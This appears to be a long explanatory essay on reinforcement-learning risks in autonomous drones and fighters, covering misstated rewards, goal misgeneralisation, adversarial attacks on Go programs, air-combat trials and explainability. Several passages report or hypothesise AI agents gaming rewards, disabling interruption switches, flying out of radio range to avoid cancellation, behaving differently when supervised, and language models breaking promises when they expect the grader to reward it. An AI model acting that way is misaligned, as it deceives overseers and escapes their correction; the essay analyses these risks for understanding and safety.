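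Other parts of the score can also change the threshold for attacking. Suppose engineers deduct a small amount, h, whenever the drone holds, because loitering drains the battery. Attacking now has a higher expected score than holding when p > (c − h)/(1 + c). With c = 9 and h = 1, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The engineers may have meant only to save battery power, but the change also makes the drone attack people it would previously have spared.

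Even a well-chosen penalty c gives little protection if the estimate of p is wrong. Suppose the system reports 0.99 for a kind of target that is lawful only 80% of the time. It attacks because 0.99 is above the bar of 0.9. The expected score is 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1, not the +0.9 implied by the system's estimate. A hundred such attacks would kill 20 civilians. If the designers changed only the penalty, they would have to set c above 99 to prevent these attacks, and the drone would then also hold its fire when it correctly reported 0.95.

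### When the score leaves something out

Researchers call a badly chosen score "reward misspecification". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small grids for studying it, each no more than ten squares across, in which an RL learner, or "agent", moves around. In several of the grids, the agent trains on a visible score, while a hidden score also counts whatever the designers care about but left out of the reward.

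In one grid, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. A box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside, where it can still be moved back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grids, reports that the short route earns 45 visible points and the longer one 43. On the hidden score, which deducts 10 for a box in a corner, the short route gets 35 and the longer one still gets 43. An agent trained on the visible score will therefore push the box into the corner to gain two points.

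Leike and colleagues ran two standard learning algorithms on the grids. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden score where the two scores differed. The researchers expected this, because they had built the grids that way and the algorithms couldn't infer what the reward omitted. The experiment doesn't measure how often real reward functions have such gaps, but it does show that better training doesn't fix them, since a more capable agent will find the short route more reliably.

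A reward can also measure the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two more of the grids. In a boat race, the agent earns points for crossing arrows that mark the course, and it can keep earning them by circling in small loops without finishing a lap. In a garden, it earns points for tomatoes that appear to be watered, and it can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. A drone scored in training on its own video of the damage would have a similar weakness, because anything that made the video look right would earn points.

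*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a more dramatic hypothetical case, in which a system tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire starts attacking building sites and fireworks. The scenario illustrates the idea well, but the paper reports no experiment, and the evidence for this kind of failure comes from much simpler tasks.

### The drone that "killed its operator"

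The most famous example of a misstated reward in a weapon is a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023, according to the society's report, reproduced in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...*. In his account, a drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes said no. "It killed the operator," Hamilton said. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages.

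The story spread quickly but had been discredited by 2 June. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that this was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Air Force Times (2023) quotes an Air Force spokesperson as saying that the service had run no such simulation. The story is therefore not evidence that any drone, real or simulated, has attacked its operator.

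It is still a fair illustration of how a reward can go wrong. Suppose a drone earns 1 point per missile site, there are ten sites, and the operator forbids three of the attacks. Obeying earns 7 points and killing the operator earns 10. If the trainers deduct 5 points for killing the operator, that option falls to 5 and obeying earns more. But destroying the tower still earns 10. The trainers can deduct points for that as well, and then for the next route, but they can only penalise routes they have thought of or seen.

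The story also depends on odd design choices. The simulation would have to include the operator and the tower as things a missile could hit, and the drone would have to discover by chance that hitting them raised its score. The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. More importantly, the drone must be able to fire when it gets no reply from the operator. If every attack required a "yes" from the operator, killing the operator would end the drone's chances of earning points. So the thought experiment is a better argument against weapons that can fire unless an operator objects than against RL itself.

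The closest real experiment is another of the grids from Leike and colleagues. The agent's path to the goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gives 8 steps for the direct route, which scores 42 if the agent gets through, and 12 steps for the detour past the button, which scores 38. A frozen agent loses a point per step until the 100-step limit, and so ends on −100. The direct route therefore scores (42 − 100)/2 = −29 on average, compared with 38 for the detour, so training favours the button even if the agent has no concept of an operator and no wish to escape control.

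How engineers build the interruption matters. Leike and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work on interruptions that override the agent's action instead of freezing the agent in place. With this kind of interruption, some learning algorithms become indifferent to being interrupted, because what they learn about an action does not depend on who chose it. Other algorithms need modification first. The result is encouraging, but the people who design the off switch need to know which algorithm trained the policy.

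### The right reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also go wrong when its reward function was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal. This requires training varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new settings, and a proxy for the intended goal that correlates with the reward in training but not later. The agent then scores badly on the reward it trained on, unlike an agent with a misstated reward, which scores well while behaving badly.

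In their main experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

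Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a crude program that just moved right, sometimes jumping, and got the coin in 55.50% by bumping into it. They also watched the trained agent jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

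The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end and not simply for the right, so Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. In another test, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so the training data gave no basis for calling either choice a mistake.

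A little variety in training can help a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues, whose company sells a different remedy, had their algorithm work out two possible goals and asked a human to pick the right one. This raised the success rate to 71.70%, but the agent still missed the coin more than a quarter of the time.

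All of these researchers knew which coincidence to break because they had put it there. A drone might train on scenes in which every hostile vehicle is driving towards a base. "Attack hostile vehicles" and "attack vehicles driving towards the base" would then earn the same score, and the second might be easier to learn. Engineers who noticed could add a few scenes with ambulances driving towards the base and hostile vehicles driving away. If they didn't notice, their tests would probably contain the same coincidence, and the drone would pass.

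Langosco and colleagues think this kind of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence. A drone that can't cope with a new place may wander off or crash, but one with the wrong goal can still navigate, evade and aim well enough to attack the wrong target.

### Unfamiliar conditions, and opponents who create them

Both possibilities are examples of distribution shift, in which the conditions of use differ from those of training. Training adjusts a network's weights to suit the situations that occur during training. It does little to control the network's output in other situations, but the network still produces one, so a system can output 0.99 when the true value is 0.8.

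Testing a policy in only some conditions can make it less reliable in others. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a weapon that trains on landscapes from around the world, but whose engineers test and adjust it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each adjustment improves its performance in Europe but may worsen it in the tropics, even though the weapon also trained on tropical scenes. The engineers would have no test results from the tropics that could reveal the decline.

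Unlike seasons and landscapes, an enemy will change in order to defeat a drone. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* reports that Hamilton, in the same London talk, cautioned against relying too much on AI because it is easy to trick. The evidence for this warning is far better than the evidence for the story that made the talk famous. Some of the best comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them.

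KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself and was much better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker could submit positions to KataGo's network and receive its outputs, but had no access to its weights. It was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. The attacker was bad at Go in general, and even amateurs could beat it.

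An earlier attacker had exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo's network to pass too soon, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule, trained again, and found the ring.

KataGo normally searches through possible continuations before it moves. Search reduced its losses, but it still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million positions per move. A version without search, but with the rule against early passing, lost all 1,048 games. A flight policy that must respond in a fraction of a second is probably closer to the version without search.

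In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences, each of which did well against the original attacker. The team then trained new attackers against the defended programs.

| Defence | Against the original attacker | Against a newly trained attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practise from positions that contain rings | Never lost | Lost up to 92% of games |
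| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Largely resistant | Lost up to 90% |
| Use a different type of network | Lost 2.5% | Lost 78% |

The first of these new attackers needed only 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and won with a slight variant of the old strategy. Human players find the variants similar and easy to counter.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and that the defences increased the compute needed for new attacks. Longer searches also helped. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, reports that one attacker's win rate against a December 2023 version of KataGo fell from 65% to 27% when the program searched 16 times as many positions. But a later attacker won 56% of games against a newer version that used the longer search. Testers can also look for weaknesses without training an attacker each time.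 *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that searches for situations in which a policy does badly.

It is unclear how much of this applies to drones. The attackers played enormous numbers of games against an exact copy of their victim, and an enemy can't do that with a drone it has only seen from the ground. The third defence suggests that access matters a lot, because the original attacker, which had never trained against the new type of network, beat it only 2.5% of the time. An army could therefore gain some protection by keeping its policy secret, but it should not count on keeping every copy out of enemy hands, because drones crash and enemies collect the wreckage. Attackers also have fewer options in Go, where they can only place a stone or pass, than on a battlefield, where they can change almost anything the drone sees. Tseng and colleagues chose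 Go because they expected it to be one of the easier places to build a robust system.

A high average score is poor evidence that a weapon will perform well against a determined opponent. KataGo had beaten the best opponents its training could produce, but it lost to a program that no sensible player would have thought to test it against.

### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, each one's behaviour is part of the conditions the others face. If one side finds a new trick, this changes which strategies work for the other side, and the other side's response changes which strategies work for the first. Training can then produce a series of strategies that nobody planned, even though the reward stays the same.

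Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* with a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an area with walls, as well as boxes and ramps that the agents could move or lock in place. The hiders scored 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. No agent got points for touching a box or a ramp. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game.

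At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and after 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before building. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies and were surprised when, by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. This worked because agents in the simulator could push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, and a box that an agent was holding moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they started building.

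The reward in this experiment was stated correctly, and the agents played well by its standard, but the researchers hadn't foreseen what playing well would involve. Box-riding also depended on a quirk of the simulator, so it would have been useless to a real robot. Baker and colleagues report that their agents were very good at finding such flaws.

A frozen policy cannot learn new strategies in the field, so an arms race like this one would have to take place in training, where engineers can watch it. But they can't watch in advance how their policy will interact with one that a rival trained separately. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an automated border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side's patrol is also automated, each might respond reasonably by the standards of its training, and the two could start a battle that neither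 government wanted. This is a conjecture, and hide-and-seek supports it only indirectly. However, neither side could rule it out by testing only its own drones.

### What carries over to a small flight policy

RL may also teach a system to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores it during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this in language models, mainly in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

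A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further RL had apparently made the model's honesty depend much more on its prediction of what the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues expect more training to strengthen this tendency, because predicting what the grader will reward helps the model earn reward in many different tasks.

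This result should not be applied to a small flight policy. Højmark and colleagues count a system as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about that grader, and they note that a system can earn high rewards without any such representation. A language model could get such beliefs from the large amount of text it is trained on about how companies train AI, but a network that turns speeds, angles and sensor readings into steering commands has no comparable source. The worry would apply more directly if a military put a language model in charge of the drone's mission.

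The older failures, misstated rewards and wrongly learned goals, have both appeared in small systems, so keeping a policy small does not prevent them. The hide-and-seek agents used a network of 1.6 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, and the CoinRun agent took about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor. Still, designers of a small policy with a narrow job can list more of the conditions it will face and vary them in training. That advantage shrinks if the job includes deciding whom to attack, because the conditions then include whatever civilians and enemies might do.

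A small policy can even behave differently when someone is watching. In another grid from Leike and colleagues, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present, and one of its inputs shows whether the supervisor is there. The highest-scoring policy takes the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away. They compare this to the diesel cars that ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. A drone could learn similar behaviour if the simulator penalised some kinds of mistake only in certain scenes, and if those scenes shared a feature the policy could recognise.

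The off-switch problem applies to drones in the same way. Suppose a drone's operator can call off an attack by radio, and every cancelled attack lowers the policy's score in training. If the simulator models radio reception, the policy may learn to favour routes behind hills, where the signal is weak. Engineers who examined the flight paths might take this for sensible use of cover, and they might be partly right.

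## What simulated and live air-combat trials have shown

Most of the failures described so far happened in games and small grids. RL has a much better record in fighter aircraft. An RL agent has beaten an experienced pilot in a simulator, and trained agents have since flown real fighters against crewed ones. As far as the organisers have disclosed, no agent released a live weapon in any of these trials.

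### From a simulator to a real F-16

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams had built agents to fly simulated F-16s against one another at close range, using only guns. Heron Systems, a small company, won with an agent it had trained with RL. The agent then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five rounds in the same simulator.

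The conditions favoured the agent. The simulator gave it the exact position and speed of its opponent, while the pilot had to look for the other aircraft through a virtual-reality headset. Simulated collisions also couldn't kill anyone, and the agent did much of its damage in head-on gun attacks, which Air Force rules forbid in training because real aircraft might hit each other.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme then put learned agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 flown by the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that an AI agent had flown it for more than 17 hours. In September 2023, the X-62A flew a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, with a pilot aboard as a failsafe (TWZ, *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*,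 2025), but DARPA did not say who won.

The following May, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) identifies the software on that flight as Shield AI's. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems in 2021, so RL probably played a part in training the software.

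As in simulation, the agents in these flights did not have to find their opponent with sensors. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the ACE agents worked the stick, rudder and throttle, but the other aircraft sent them its own data. An enemy would not transmit its position this way. The data amounted to perhaps fewer than 100 numbers at a time, while real sensors can produce megabits every second. Search, an Air Force test pilot, adds that the X-62A had not yet faced contested conditions or an uncooperative opponent.

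### Long-range combat over the Baltic

Fighter pilots now expect to fight mostly with missiles beyond visual range, where they depend on radar and other sensors to know what is out there. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026) describes close-range mock dogfights between AI-enabled fighters as routine and long-range combat as the next step.

Sweden began to take that step in 2025. The German defence company Helsing (2025) announced that its agent Centaur had flown a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea in tests from 28 May to 3 June. Unlike most organisers of such trials, Helsing names the training method, which was RL through self-play, with the agent practising against copies of itself. Helsing says this gives Centaur decades of virtual combat experience in as little as 24 hours.

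On the third of three flights, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D. TWZ reports that the testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some scenarios cut off the Gripen E's data from its command-and-control network. This test was more demanding than the ACE flights because Centaur used the aircraft's own sensors and sometimes had no network data. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

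Centaur "gave fire commands to the pilot", according to Helsing, or "cued the pilot to fire", according to Saab (2025). The weapons were simulated, and the pilot had to act before an attack could happen, so Centaur did not hold the decision to kill. The software did work out when to shoot, but Helsing does not say whether the trained network or a hand-written rule produced the cue. If the network did, the need for the pilot to pull the trigger was the only thing that kept the decision to attack from being a learned one.

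Neither company published a score. Helsing says Centaur has "human-level capabilities" to control aircraft in complex missions, and the Saab test pilot Marcus Wandt told reporters that a human pilot could no longer count on winning against an AI-supported opponent. Both have an interest in selling the system. Their account is good evidence that an RL agent can fly a long-range engagement in a real fighter, but three flights without a published result give little indication of how often it would win.

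Saab has since flown its own agents on the Gripen E. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) says the agents use "various AI techniques" and spent millions of simulated flight hours learning from how well their actions met set objectives. That sounds like RL, though Halldale does not use the term. Saab intends the agents to support a pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside a crewed one.

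### Strange manoeuvres and a real sensor

In autumn 2025, students at the Test Pilot School tested whether Lockheed Martin's agents could dodge simulated missiles while flying a real aircraft, the X-62A. The engineers had trained the agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, a standard way to prepare a policy for distribution shift. They hoped the real aircraft would behave like some mixture of the simulated versions. Aerospace America reports that at least five agents reached the final phase of about six flights, and Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points.

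The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. They took back control once the missile had hit or missed, or when the agent exceeded a safety limit. The agents mostly rolled and weaved as a fighter pilot would. To go left, however, one banked right and pushed the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. Participants told Aerospace America that the agents sometimes manoeuvred in ways a pilot would not recognise as traditional missile evasion.

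The manoeuvre was odd, but it may have been a good way to escape. The crew could find out quickly whether it worked, because the missile would either hit or miss. An odd choice of target is harder to judge, because the evidence that it was wrong may be in the wreckage or may never be found.

The project tested whether skills learned in simulation would carry over to a real aircraft, and the participants agreed that they did. It was not designed to measure how often the agents escaped, and in some scenarios escape was impossible.

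In April 2026, the X-62A flew with a live sensor, an infrared pod that tracked a T-38 training jet and fed the data to an AI agent. The agent flew the X-62A into what Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls a "tactical intercept position", completing 27 of these intercepts over eight flights. AIN's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026) confirms that the T-38 had a pilot, and a photograph in D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) shows two people leaving for one of the flights. Earlier tests had relied more heavily on simulated target data (Ryan, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, 2026), so these flights partly closed the gap that Search had pointed out. Lockheed Martin does not mention RL or weapon release.

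The X-62A is one of a kind, and DARPA wants to test agents on ordinary fighters too. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted under the VENOM programme. A pilot sits in the cockpit and can change between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA will use the converted aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which focuses on long-range combat between groups of aircraft and eventually aims to have pilots command teams of uncrewed ones. DARPA does not say how the agent learned to fly or whether it can release weapons. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in real war and whether people could trust it.

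| Trial | Task | RL? | Could the agent fire? | Safety arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Close-range gunfight with a human pilot | Yes | Simulated gun only | Simulator |
| X-62A, 2023 | Mock dogfight with a crewed F-16 | Probably | Mock combat only | Pilot aboard |
| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | Long-range mock combat with a crewed Gripen D | Yes | No, it cued the pilot; weapons simulated | Safety pilot aboard |
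| X-62A, 2025 | Evade simulated missiles | Not stated | Not part of the task | Two-person crew |
| X-62A, April 2026 | Intercept a crewed T-38 | Not stated | Not stated | Crew aboard |
| Converted F-16, 2026 | Test flights under AI control | Not stated | Not stated | Pilot with a switch |
| Gripen E with Saab's agents, 2026 | Long-range combat scenarios | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

DARPA calls the switch a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024) also promises that humans "will remain on-the-loop" and have final decision-making authority. This could mean that a human must approve the system's actions or, as the phrase usually implies, can only veto them.

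The pilots in these trials were mainly guarding against a crash. Each sat in the aircraft, felt its movements, and had no other aircraft to look after. Supervising several armed drones from the ground over a radio link is much harder, and the trials did not test it. Other work on the X-62A is meant to reduce reliance on a person's reactions. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* mentions flights that tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

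### An opaque node in a readable tree

None of these trials required the learned policy to control everything. Engineers can confine it to one part of an otherwise readable program, and a Brazilian team did this in a simulator, using a learned policy only for combat.

The readable program was a behaviour tree. In *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) explain that such a program starts at the root of the tree at every time step and works down through the branches. One type of node tries its branches in order until one succeeds. It could first deal with collision risks, then incoming missiles, then low fuel, and turn to fighting only if none of these needed attention. An engineer can later trace the program's path through the tree to explain why the aircraft turned for home.

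Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, replaced only the engagement node with an RL policy. They left the branches for avoiding collisions, reacting to threats, patrolling, flying in formation and returning to base unchanged. Two simulated F-16s faced two others, starting head-on and 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. The policy flew either the leading aircraft or both aircraft on its side, depending on the version of the task. It chose a heading and a speed about every five seconds. The paper does not list releasing a missile among the policy's actions.

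The team compared four standard RL algorithms, training each five times. One earned the highest reward in both versions, another learned steadily but settled at a lower reward, and the other two did poorly. Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots then watched recordings of the best policy. They recognised behaviour from their own training, including mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres, although nobody had told the agents to cooperate.

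Dantas and colleagues do not report how often the policy won. The reward measured how well the pair had positioned itself against its opponents, so a high score does not show that both aircraft survived. The team interprets the best policy's short fights and high reward as a sign of decisive engagements, but a fight ended when either side lost an aircraft or when a higher-priority branch took over. The aircraft also flew at a constant altitude against opponents that followed fixed rules and never adapted. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained this way may be too closely fitted to a predictable enemy, which seems a serious limitation given what happened to KataGo.

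The team argues that replacing one node kept the system inspectable. This is true of when the policy takes over and what can interrupt it. An investigator could establish that the aircraft was fighting at 10:42 and broke off at 10:44 because a missile was approaching. The aircraft's actions during those two minutes would be much harder to explain, and they matter most to anyone asking why a person died. The branches that stayed readable mostly protect the aircraft and its formation, and would do little to protect the people it might attack.

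A policy that only steers can still determine which aircraft is attacked. Suppose a readable rule launches a missile at any hostile aircraft that is ahead and within range. Two hostile aircraft approach, one to the left and one to the right, and the policy turns left, so the rule fires at the one on the left. The log would correctly record that the target was hostile, ahead and in range, but the policy's turn determined which aircraft met those conditions. The Brazilian pilots noticed something like this in the recordings and called it "adaptive targeting".

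How troubling this is depends on what the readable nodes have determined first. If people have confirmed that both aircraft are lawful targets, the opaque part chooses only which to attack first, and a commander may reasonably accept that. But if the policy turns the drone so that unidentified aircraft also come into range, and the rule fires at them, nobody has made that choice in a form that anyone can check. The design could be reversed, with a learned policy for flying and readable rules for when and whom to attack. That would probably reduce combat performance somewhat, but the opaque part would only fly the aircraft, where mistakes are easier to see and a safety pilot can correct them. Dantas and colleagues plan to go further in the other direction by adding the probability of a kill to the reward.

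### What 27 intercepts can prove

Suppose that a policy fails in a fraction p of encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

If n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 27 clean intercepts, that limit is 11%, and the exact calculation gives 10.5%. The April flights are therefore compatible with an agent that never fails, and also with one that fails about one time in ten.

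Even this assumes no failures. Lockheed Martin reports 27 intercepts but not the number of attempts. If the agent had failed in three of 30 attempts, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 24%.

The intercepts were also not fully independent, because those on the same flight shared the same weather, sensor and probably target pilot. If haze would have spoiled every intercept on a given day, the eight flights are closer to eight trials than to 27, and the limit rises to about 31%.

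To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At the April rate of three to four intercepts per flight, that would take almost 9,000 flights. One failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

Testers could run most trials in a simulator and use a few live flights to check its accuracy. Lockheed Martin says that its agents train on billions of simulated missions, and a simulator can easily run 30,000 more. This approach is reasonable for testing how a policy flies, because engineers can measure how an F-16 responds to its controls and compare the result with the simulation. It is much less convincing for testing the decision to attack. Nobody has an equally well-tested model of how drivers behave at a checkpoint or how an enemy would disguise a lorry, so 30,000 runs without an error would mainly show that the policy works under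 the simulator's assumptions about them.

Frequent updates make the problem worse. Lockheed Martin is proud that its engineers could correct an agent and send a new version to the X-62A within hours, and Antoine Bordes of Helsing told reporters that being able to change the model was a key success of the Gripen trials. That speed would be valuable in war, but a retrained network is a different policy, and the earlier version's clean record does not automatically apply to it. An air force that updated its drones every week could never collect 30,000 live trials of any one version, so it would have to show that each update preserved the tested behaviour, which is difficult when nobody can interpret the network.

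The bound also covers only failures that could have occurred in the trials. In April, a failure would have meant not reaching a good position behind or beside a T-38 that the people involved had already chosen as the target. The agent had no chance to attack the wrong aircraft, so none of the 27 trials so far tested whether it would. Centaur's flights against a known opponent didn't test this either. Air combat also usually takes place with few civilians nearby, so even a long record without failures there would not establish that an agent is safe to use in a village.

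A relevant trial would have to include encounters where the right decision is to hold fire, such as an airliner off its route or a fighter whose pilot is trying to surrender, and count every attack on them as a failure. It would also need opponents who had studied the policy and were trying to make it fail. The 3/n rule would still apply, separately to each kind of encounter the testers had thought to include.

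## Whether a learned policy can be explained

When a drone's readable program hands control to a learned policy, its log records the handover but not the reasons for what the policy does next. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) describes this lack of explanations as a constraint on the military use of RL. Researchers have developed several ways to explain what a policy does, and how useful these are depends on who is asking and how much time that person has.

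### Who needs an explanation

The European aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes between explanations for an AI system's developers, for its operational users, and for those who govern and maintain it afterwards, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025). A similar division suits an armed drone.

Before approval, a reviewer has to learn which situations would lead the policy to attack, including those the tests missed, and may have months to do so. During an attack, the operator has to learn, perhaps within seconds, whether this decision is based on a mistake. Afterwards, an investigator knows what the drone did, but has to find out which features of the scene caused it and whether other drones with the same policy would do the same.

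*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 176 works that explain a whole policy and 90 that explain a single action, but only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. An investigator may well need an explanation of a sequence, because a policy that only steers the drone can determine who dies through a series of turns, none of which is an attack.

### How the main methods work

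Many RL systems estimate, for each available action, the total future reward that would follow from it, and then take the action with the highest estimate. A single number does not tell anyone what went into it. Engineers can therefore split the reward into named parts and train a separate estimate for each:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and each term on the right is the expected future reward of one kind. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) displayed these terms as bars on a screen.

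In the earlier example, attacking scores 1 if the target is lawful and −9 if it is a civilian. If the policy's estimates imply a 95% chance that the target is lawful, attacking has one bar of +0.95 for hitting a lawful target and another of −0.45 for the risk to a civilian. The total is +0.50, against 0 for holding, so the drone attacks. A reviewer can see how much the civilian risk counted. The bars also describe the real calculation, because the system adds these same numbers to choose its action. But the bars are only predictions, and a reviewer can't tell from them whether the 95% estimate is far too high or what about the target led to it.

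In *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (2024), Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues applied reward splitting to simulated dogfights to find which kinds of reward dominated in different tactical positions. They had noticed that an earlier agent, playing against itself from a symmetrical start, performed inconsistently across different parts of the fight. To make the decisions easier to interpret, they reduced the fight from three dimensions to two and gave the agent a small set of possible actions, so the agent they explained was much simpler than the earlier one.

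Another method is to start a simulator from the same situation, force a different action, and compare the rewards that follow with those of the chosen action. In a 2025 study of a simulated fighter jet, researchers scored alternative actions over 1,000 episodes and presented the results as a heatmap. Such a heatmap can show where another action would have earned more reward than the one the policy chose, but not what in the scene led the network to its choice. It also repeats any mistake in the reward function or the simulator.

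Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose that holding fire would have scored 10 points more than attacking in 5 of 1,000 episodes, because the target was a civilian, and 0.1 points less in the other 995. On average, attacking scores higher by (99.5 − 50)/1,000, or about 0.05 points. The heatmap would show attacking as the better choice and would not show the five civilians.

Saliency maps highlight the inputs that most influence a decision. To find them, a program changes each input slightly, or calculates what a slight change would do, and compares the effects on the output. Mehmeti and colleagues made saliency maps for an RL agent that steered one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. Two of the agent's six inputs were the coordinates of the zone's centre. These had the most influence as the aircraft passed the zone, and the distance to the destination mattered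 more later. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the agent shifting its priorities from safety to its goal. However, the zone was always in the same place, so the agent had no opportunity to learn how to avoid a zone elsewhere. The influence of the coordinates therefore does not show that the agent would avoid the zone if it moved.

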